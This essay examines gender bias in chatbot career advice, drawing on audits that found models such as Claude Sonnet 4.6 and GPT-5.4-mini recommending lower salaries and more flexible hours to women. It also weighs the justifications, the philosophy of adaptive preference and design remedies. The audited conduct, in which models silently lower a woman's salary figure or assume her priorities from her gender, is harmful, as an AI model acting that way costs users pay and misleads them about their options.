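The last step may matter less than it seems. Gallen and Wasserman point out that professionals' advice can lag behind changes in working life, such as the spread of remote work. A model trained on decades of text could have the same problem and pass on old assumptions about women's careers without any new data from its users.

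Even if every step happens, the gap doesn't have to keep growing. Suppose that ordinary discrimination creates a pay gap of $1,000, that models' advice reproduces the whole existing gap, and that a third of any gap in advice carries over into women's pay. The first round of advice adds $333, the next adds $111, and the total gap levels off at $1,500. If the discrimination then ended, the gap would fall to $500 in the next round and $167 in the one after, whereas without the chatbots it would have disappeared at once. Under these assumptions, the advice makes the gap larger and slower to disappear, but can't sustain it by itself.

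### What a $5,820 gap could add up to

If the whole $5,820 gap from Born and colleagues' audit of four models passed into a woman's starting salary, and her pay and a man's both rose by 3% a year, the total difference over *n* years would be

total = starting gap × (1.03ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.03

Over 30 years, this comes to about $277,000. If prices also rose by 3% a year, that would be worth about $175,000 in today's money.

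But probably only part of the gap in advice would reach pay. If 37% of the difference in advice reached requests, as in the pension experiment, and 91% of the difference in requests reached offers, as on Hired, then about 34% of the gap in advice would reach offers. These percentages come from different people making different decisions, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

| Starting gap in advice | Total over 30 years if all of it reaches pay | Total if 34% reaches pay |
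|---|---|---|
| $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, first names) | $757,000 | $255,000 |
| $5,820 (average of four models, first names) | $277,000 | $93,000 |
| $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B, first names) | $76,000 | $26,000 |
| $342 (average gap between the highest and lowest groups in Neplenbroek and colleagues' test with real conversations) | $16,000 | $5,500 |

The choice of audit therefore affects the total even more than the assumption about how much of the gap carries over into actual pay. The calculation also assumes that the first salary affects every later one. If a woman changed jobs after five years and her new employer ignored her old salary, the $5,820 gap would cost her at most about $31,000. But if she consulted the same chatbot before each new job, the gap could return each time.

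### What could break the loop

Published pay figures let people check a chatbot's advice. The change on Hired shows how well this can work. Roussille also cites several field studies in which accurate information or pay transparency corrected workers' beliefs about wages and narrowed the gender pay gap. Fixed pay scales would go further, since a low request can't reduce a non-negotiable salary.

Pay transparency helps less with company shares, client work or flexible hours, which employers often negotiate privately. Explaining what each choice costs may help with these. Born and colleagues cite research by Jalal in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when the long-term effect on pay was clear. If some women rank flexible hours highly because they don't know the cost, a chatbot that recommends flexible hours without mentioning the cost will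 reinforce that preference.

Other advisers can also correct a low figure, but only if they don't share the model's assumptions. The professionals in Gallen and Wasserman's experiment emphasized work-life balance to women, just as Born and colleagues' models did. A woman who consulted both might take their agreement as confirmation. A colleague who knows what the company pays would be more useful than someone with only a general impression of what women want.

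Some users will ignore the advice. In the pension experiment, 19% of participants kept their original portfolios, and most of the others moved only part of the way toward the advice. A user who already has a figure in mind is probably the least likely to be swayed by a low answer, while one who asks because she has no idea what to request has little to compare it with. She may also be right to worry about asking for too much, since Roussille cites laboratory experiments in which encouraging women to negotiate left them worse off. On Hired, however, women raised their requests to about the level of men's with no sign of a penalty.

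## Whether advice should depend on group membership, and what to do instead

A chatbot that advises women and men differently may be justified. There is some evidence that women tend to want different things from a job than men do, and that they take a bigger risk when they bargain. If so, identical advice could serve them worse. Critics of tailored advice can also insult a woman by calling her modest goals an adaptive preference, meaning one she formed because her options were limited.

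### What women want on average

If more women than men would give up some pay for flexible hours, a model that gives flexible hours high priority when advising a woman is making a sensible guess, which will be right more often than the same guess about a man. On this view, the differences reported as bias in the audits reflect accurate guesses about what users want.

Born and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that applying a group's average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They add that the average reflects workplace norms, the caregiving that women expect to do, and how much different working arrangements set back a career.

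People accept some guesses based on group averages, such as higher car insurance premiums for young drivers, so calling advice "statistical discrimination" doesn't show that it is wrong. A better argument is that gender is a poor predictor of what a person wants. Jalal (2026), in *Screening Women Out?*, surveyed job-seekers in Pakistan and found that women were seven percentage points more likely than men to prefer remote jobs. A gap of that size is most useful to an adviser if 53.5% of women and 46.5% of men prefer remote work. Recommending it to every woman and no man would then suit 53.5% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss and nearly everyone if the adviser asked each person.

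The models that Born and colleagues audited seem to have relied on gender more heavily than such a gap would justify. If remote work had a 50% chance of making a man's top ten, it had a 70% chance of making a woman's. The survey was Pakistani and the audit was American, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But an accurate model would have to match the size of the real difference as well as its direction, and Born and colleagues didn't test whether the models did.

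For their second reply, Born and colleagues cite Jalal as evidence that gender differences in preferences shrink when the long-term cost in pay is clear. Jalal's main experiment tested the narrower effect of stating a job's current salary in the advertisement. It covered 20,088 jobs at 8,906 firms on Pakistan's largest job-search website. Employers had to post the salary for a random selection of jobs and could choose whether to post it for the rest.

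Large firms paid more, offered less flexibility and hid their salaries more often. Requiring employers to post salaries raised women's applications to these firms by 95% and men's by 59%, although the pay and conditions there had not changed. Without posted salaries, remote jobs drew 167% more applications from women than other jobs did. The requirement reduced this gap by 82 percentage points.

The women in these results chose differently because they could now see how much pay flexibility cost them. The results don't show that their preferences changed. Tastes are fixed in Jalal's model, and the women surveyed did value flexibility slightly more than men. In a further experiment with invented jobs, remote work stopped mattering to women once they saw what the large firm paid. But the salaries shown were 10% to 20% higher than each person expected, so the women were choosing unusually good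 pay over remote work.

Jalal's data also show a weakness in the accuracy defence. Women applied less to better-paid jobs when advertisements hid the salary, but when advertisements showed it, they favoured those jobs almost as strongly as men did. A model trained on applications made without salary information could describe women's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what a well-informed woman would choose.

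Averages can support the opposite advice. Tadjfar and Wang (2025), in *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, studied job offers to graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within the same employer and occupation, women's first offers were lower than men's, and the whole gap was in signing bonuses and equity. The women negotiated as often and as successfully as the men. An adviser who knew this would tell a woman to look closely at the equity in her offer, but the models in Born and colleagues' audit ranked equity lower for women.

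### When bargaining costs women more

Asking for less might protect a woman whose employer dislikes women who bargain. Bowles, one of Born's co-authors, helped show that this risk exists. In *Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations*, Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2007) asked 119 students to judge a candidate for a bank internship. The students were less inclined to hire candidates who had asked for more pay and benefits, and this effect was more than twice as large for women. In a second experiment, 236 adults judged an internal candidate for a management job. Asking for more money had no significant effect on their willingness to work with a man, but clearly reduced their willingness to work with a woman.

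These experiments give only weak support for lowering a woman's salary figure, because they compared asking with not asking. In the second experiment, women faced a larger penalty than men whether they asked simply or assertively. If employers penalize a woman for asking at all, she takes the same risk by asking for $135,000 as by asking for $140,000, and stands to earn less.

Newer evidence suggests that the amount does matter. Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026), in *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*, paid 493 recruiters in the United States and Canada to evaluate 16 software engineers each. Every candidate had countered an informal offer of $130,000, and the employer's salary range went up to $155,000. Recruiters recommended about $14,600 more for candidates whose counteroffers were above the target, with little difference between women and men. But they took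 a high counteroffer as a sign of skill in men and not in women. High counteroffers also led to more rejections, and the increase was about three percentage points larger for women.

The researchers then estimated the best counteroffer for each candidate. It was about 12% above the first offer for women (roughly $145,500) and 21% to 30% above for men (about $157,000 to $168,500). This difference is larger than the $5,820 average gap that Born and colleagues found, and is strong evidence that a lower figure can sometimes be good advice for a woman.

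The experiment still doesn't justify what the models did. It tested counteroffers from people who already had an offer, which Chotiputsilp and colleagues distinguish from initial requests. On the recruitment website that Roussille studied, women raised their initial requests and received no fewer offers. The extra rejections in the experiment came entirely from recruiters who had favoured men when choosing their top candidates. A woman who held back with any other recruiter would probably lose money and gain nothing.

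The right figure therefore depends on who the recruiter is and how badly the woman needs the job. The model usually lacks this information, which she may have, so it should tell her about the risk and let her decide. Suppose Claire has an offer of $130,000 from an employer whose posted range ends at $155,000. If the model lowers its figure without saying so and tells her to ask for $145,000, she will probably assume the job can't pay more. A better answer would explain that $150,000 is still within the range, that higher requests lead to more rejections, and that some recruiters react worse when a woman makes them. If she has another offer, she may decide to ask for $165,000 anyway.

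A model that silently lowers the figure can also count the same risk twice. *Explaining gender differences in negotiation* (2026), which replicated an earlier experiment, found that women more readily expected negative evaluations and asked for lower salaries as a result. If a woman has already taken $5,000 off her request for this reason, a model that takes off another $5,000 without telling her makes the request too cautious.

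Warnings have drawbacks too. In Gallen and Wasserman's research, reading about the long hours in consulting put women off more than men, and a warning about recruiters might do the same. A reasonable compromise is to warn everyone about very high counteroffers, since these led to more rejections for men as well, and to add the evidence about women when a user asks about it or seems worried.

The same argument for caution applies to class. PsyPost's *Lower class employees face greater professional backlash for negotiating their salaries* describes an experiment with 1,133 human resources professionals. They rated a male candidate as less cooperative when he negotiated, and the drop was much larger if his résumé and interview suggested a lower-class background. An adviser who always adjusted for such reactions would tell poorer people to ask for less because employers look down on them.

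Advice to ask for less might be prudent for each person and still harm the group, because a request seems stranger when few people like the candidate make it. In Chotiputsilp and colleagues' survey, 91% of recruiters said high counteroffers were common, but only 62% said they were common among women. A careers counsellor who urges a few clients to be cautious won't change how common recruiters think these requests are, but a chatbot with millions of users might.

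Employers can reduce the risk itself. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Having More Power at the Bargaining Table Helps Women*, Halevy argues that encouraging women to be more ambitious is not enough and that organizations should make it clearer how negotiations work. Chotiputsilp and colleagues tested one such change by telling some recruiters that the employer had published its salary range. Without the published range, making a high counteroffer lowered women's chance of being recommended for a senior job by 11 percentage points relative to men's, compared with about two points with it. The published range did not reduce the extra rejections.

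### Respect for the person asking

Even a well-meant attempt to raise a woman's ambitions can be disrespectful, as the philosopher Uma Narayan argues in the essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002). Narayan writes that outsiders tend to see women in restrictive communities either as prisoners, who follow every custom against their will, or as dupes, who accept every custom without question.

The women Narayan describes, from a Sufi community in Old Delhi, fit neither description. They found the veil uncomfortable and disliked some of the limits on their movements, but they also valued the respectability it brought. Narayan compares this to accepting a bundle that a person can't split up. The women knew what they were giving up, and Narayan thinks others should treat the choice as theirs, even though a fairer society would have given them better options.

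A woman who asks for flexible hours may be making the same kind of choice. Her circumstances could include a partner who works nights, a nursery that closes at five and a manager who rewards staying late. She may have chosen well even if she resents having to choose. A chatbot that treated her request as a symptom of low ambition would be second-guessing her with less information about her life than she has. It would probably also be inconsistent, because few people would question a man who asked for equity and never thought of parental leave, although his upbringing may have shaped his wishes just as much.

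Harriet Baber goes further in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) and doubts that many of the standard examples involve adapted preferences. Jayamma, Nussbaum's brick carrier, accepted lower pay than the men, but this doesn't show that she preferred it. Protesting would probably have achieved nothing, and she would presumably have taken the men's wage if someone had offered it. On Baber's account, she was not getting what she wanted. Jalal's results fit this account well. Many women who had seemed to prefer flexible jobs at small firms applied to large ones when they could see the pay.

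Baber's argument also simplifies the adviser's job. If people already want better options, an adviser doesn't have to correct their desires and only needs to tell them what is available.

Khader agrees that outsiders often mistake a reasonable trade-off for a distorted preference, but thinks some people do come to accept things that damage their basic well-being. Khader treats a suspicion of this as a reason to ask the person about the preference and let them explain or reconsider it, but not as a justification for overruling them. This seems the best approach for a chatbot, which often has only a sentence or two to show why someone wants something.

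These arguments don't justify the advice that Born and colleagues found. Narayan defends choices that women have made, but the invented users in the audit hadn't made any. A model that puts flexible hours first for a woman who hasn't mentioned them is adding that preference itself.

### Three requests and how to answer them

The strength of the objection from agency depends on what the user has said. In each of these examples, Claire has an offer for a marketing manager job.

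Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help getting flexible hours. She has stated her goal, so a good answer helps her reach it. The chatbot could suggest that she propose a specific schedule, explain how colleagues can reach her, offer to review the arrangement after three months, and get the agreement in writing. It should not ask whether she really wants flexibility or give her a plan for a higher salary instead.

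The chatbot can still briefly add that flexible hours don't have to mean lower pay, and that she can negotiate both. If the employer offers a four-day week at 80% of a $120,000 salary, the chatbot should point out before she decides that this would cost her $24,000 a year, and that the deal would be bad if she ended up doing five days' work in four.

Now suppose she asks what she should negotiate for. She hasn't expressed a wish yet, so the chatbot has nothing to defer to and its own choices matter most. A good answer would give her the salary figure it would give Matthew and then list the other main possibilities in a few groups:

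- money, such as a signing bonus or equity
- time and place, such as leave, flexible hours or remote work
- career, such as a better title, important clients or an early pay review
- security, such as severance pay or help with relocation

The chatbot could then ask which of these matters most to her and offer to draft the request. If she says she wants to be home by six, it can move flexible hours to the top, and she will still have seen the alternatives. If she doesn't want to answer questions, the chatbot can start with salary, which is a sensible default for everyone because later percentage raises build on it.

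Finally, suppose the employer has offered $120,000 and she asks whether it would be greedy to request $122,000. She wants more money and believes $2,000 is about as much as she can decently ask for. Respecting what she wants doesn't require accepting that belief, which may be wrong. The women in Roussille's study asked for more after they saw what similar candidates were getting.

The chatbot should first answer her question by telling her that $122,000 is a modest request and suggesting how to word it. If it can find posted salaries for similar jobs at $125,000 to $140,000, it should then mention them, say that $130,000 would also be an ordinary request, and ask whether she has a reason for the smaller figure. She may know that the employer is a small charity with a fixed budget, in which case $122,000 could be right. It shouldn't tell her that she undervalues herself, because one cautious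 sentence is poor evidence for that.

The same approach suits the cautious questions about savings that Choukhmane and colleagues collected. A chatbot can explain where to keep cash safely and then ask when the person will need the money, because someone who won't need it for 20 years may want to consider shares.

### Ignoring the user's characteristics

A chatbot's answers depend on how a company designs it. Companies could make chatbots ignore a user's characteristics, ask users about their priorities, show everyone the full range of options, or counter stereotypes.

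The companies' published rules come closest to asking models to ignore users' demographic characteristics. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has told them to apply consistent standards and avoid stereotypes. It also tells them not to favour people because of demographic traits when giving advice that could affect access to opportunities. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to guess a user's age from inconclusive signs and to respect people's right to make their own decisions.

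Publishing such rules doesn't ensure that models follow them. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave women lower salary figures in Born and colleagues' audit. Models also shouldn't ignore everything about a user, because some characteristics, such as a disability, can affect which suggestions a person can use.

Wang and colleagues tested a more selective approach. They told five models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the user's profile and past conversations. The table shows the share of useful options that each model included, and how much of the loss the extra step recovered.

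| Model | Profile and memory | Profile and memory, with reflection | No user information | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 45.4% | 86.5% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 38.9% | 83.0% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 36.6% | 42.1% | 84.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% | 53.1% | 77.8% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | 36.3% | 71.3% | 29% |

Reflection worked much better against needless remarks about the user, such as telling a retired police officer that economic statistics are like crime statistics. On a scale where 100 means no such remarks, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0. Visible personalization is evidently easier to remove than its effect on the options. A company that checked only for needless remarks could believe it had solved the problem while its chatbot still left out most of the useful suggestions.

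It might work better for the model to list the options without using the profile, then use the profile to mark those that seem to fit the user, while still showing the others. Wang and colleagues didn't test this design.

### Asking users what they value

A model can ask users about their priorities instead of guessing them from group membership. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared the two approaches using 152 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, including achievement, power and security. Llama 3.1 8B gave advice on invented dilemmas, with different information about the person each time. Another model rated how strongly the advice expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's own priorities.

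The average correlation was 0.131 when the model had no information about the person and 0.133 when it had their age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Demographic information was therefore almost useless for matching advice to a person's values, which is further evidence against the accuracy defence. The correlation rose to 0.292 when the model had the full value profile, and to 0.372 when it had only the values that mattered most for the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern.

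To select those values, the software gave each one a score:

*s* = *u* × *r*

Here *u* is how important the value is to the person compared with their other values, and *r* is its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose someone with *u* = 1.2 for achievement and 0.8 for security asks whether to leave a safe job for a risky promotion. Both values are fully relevant (*r* = 1), so their scores are 1.2 and 0.8. If no other value scores higher, the software prompts the model to emphasize these two. It also prompts the model to give less weight to relevant values that matter little to the person.

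That last instruction could reinforce an adaptive preference. Someone who stopped caring about achievement because it seemed out of reach would score low on achievement in the questionnaire, and the model would then play it down further. The questionnaire doesn't measure how people came to hold their current values.

A closer match also doesn't guarantee better advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured which values the answers expressed, but not whether the answers helped anyone. Human readers saw only a small difference, rating the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 out of 6 when answers used the selected values and 4.44 without personalization.

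The match was also weakest for people who most valued things like achievement, power and wealth. The researchers suspect that models lean towards caution and concern for others by default, which would make the most ambitious users the hardest to advise well. They also warn that advice built on someone's values may be more persuasive, including when it is meant to exploit that person. They argue that companies should use value profiles only with consent that users can withdraw.

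For a single job offer, asking the user what matters most to them may be enough. But people can't ask for things they have never heard of, so the question works best with a list of possibilities.

### Showing everyone the range or pushing against the stereotype

Giving everyone the same broad range of options requires no guess about who is asking. It can still help one group more than another. In Jalal's experiment, women and men saw the same salaries, and women's applications to large firms rose more. Jalal estimates that this made a typical woman 18% more likely to get a job at a large firm. A shared list would also help men, since the models Born and colleagues tested mentioned parental leave less often to men.

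A full list can be tiring to read, and the items at the top will probably get the most attention. Grouping the options and keeping the groups in the same order for everyone would help. Someone who wants a single recommendation should still get one, with a short note on the main alternatives.

A model could push against the stereotype by telling women to ask for more than men, or by putting equity first for women and parental leave first for men. Born and colleagues suggest that companies could design a system to counteract stereotypes, but they didn't test one. A higher figure might help offset the tendency of some women to lower their own requests. But this kind of advice would still treat a woman according to her group, and it would be wrong for someone with good reasons to want flexible hours. Telling women to ask for more could also be risky, because Chotiputsilp and colleagues' estimates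 suggest that women lose more jobs than men do when they make very high counteroffers.

Users might reject advice that ignores their group membership. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with more than 200 college students, who often preferred career recommendations that took their gender into account. Some turned down careers dominated by the other gender even when those careers matched their interests.

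The most promising design is probably to show every user the range of options and then ask about priorities. This way, the model follows the user's stated wishes without assuming that she already knew what was available. Salary figures shouldn't depend on the user's priorities, which don't change what a job pays. For these figures, the model should ignore gender and explain any risks separately.

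### Checking for what is missing

Companies also need a way to tell whether a remedy works. Kartholy and colleagues built a chatbot on a Mistral model to help students choose among the University of Maryland's 22 engineering programmes. They instructed it to avoid words such as "usually" and "typically", which often introduce stereotypes. They then searched its answers to 75 questions for stereotyped phrases, found none and reported a bias rate of 0%.

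The search was partly for words that the chatbot was instructed not to use, so this result was likely whether or not its advice was biased. Only eight of the questions disclosed anything about the student's identity. Even with a perfect test, finding no bias in eight answers would be consistent with bias in as many as about 30% of such answers. Kartholy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that their method may miss subtle bias.

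A search for stereotyped phrases can miss false information given to only one group. When a student excited about biomedical engineering asked which courses to take first, the chatbot wrongly replied that Maryland had no dedicated programme. Nothing suggests that the student's identity caused the error. But if the chatbot had made it only for women, the answers would have contained no stereotyped phrases and the measured bias would still have been zero.

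A better test would count how often the chatbot recommended each of the 22 programmes. If the chatbot suggested aerospace engineering to Matthew in half of its answers and to Claire in a third, the counts would show the difference even if every answer was polite, accurate and free of stereotypes.
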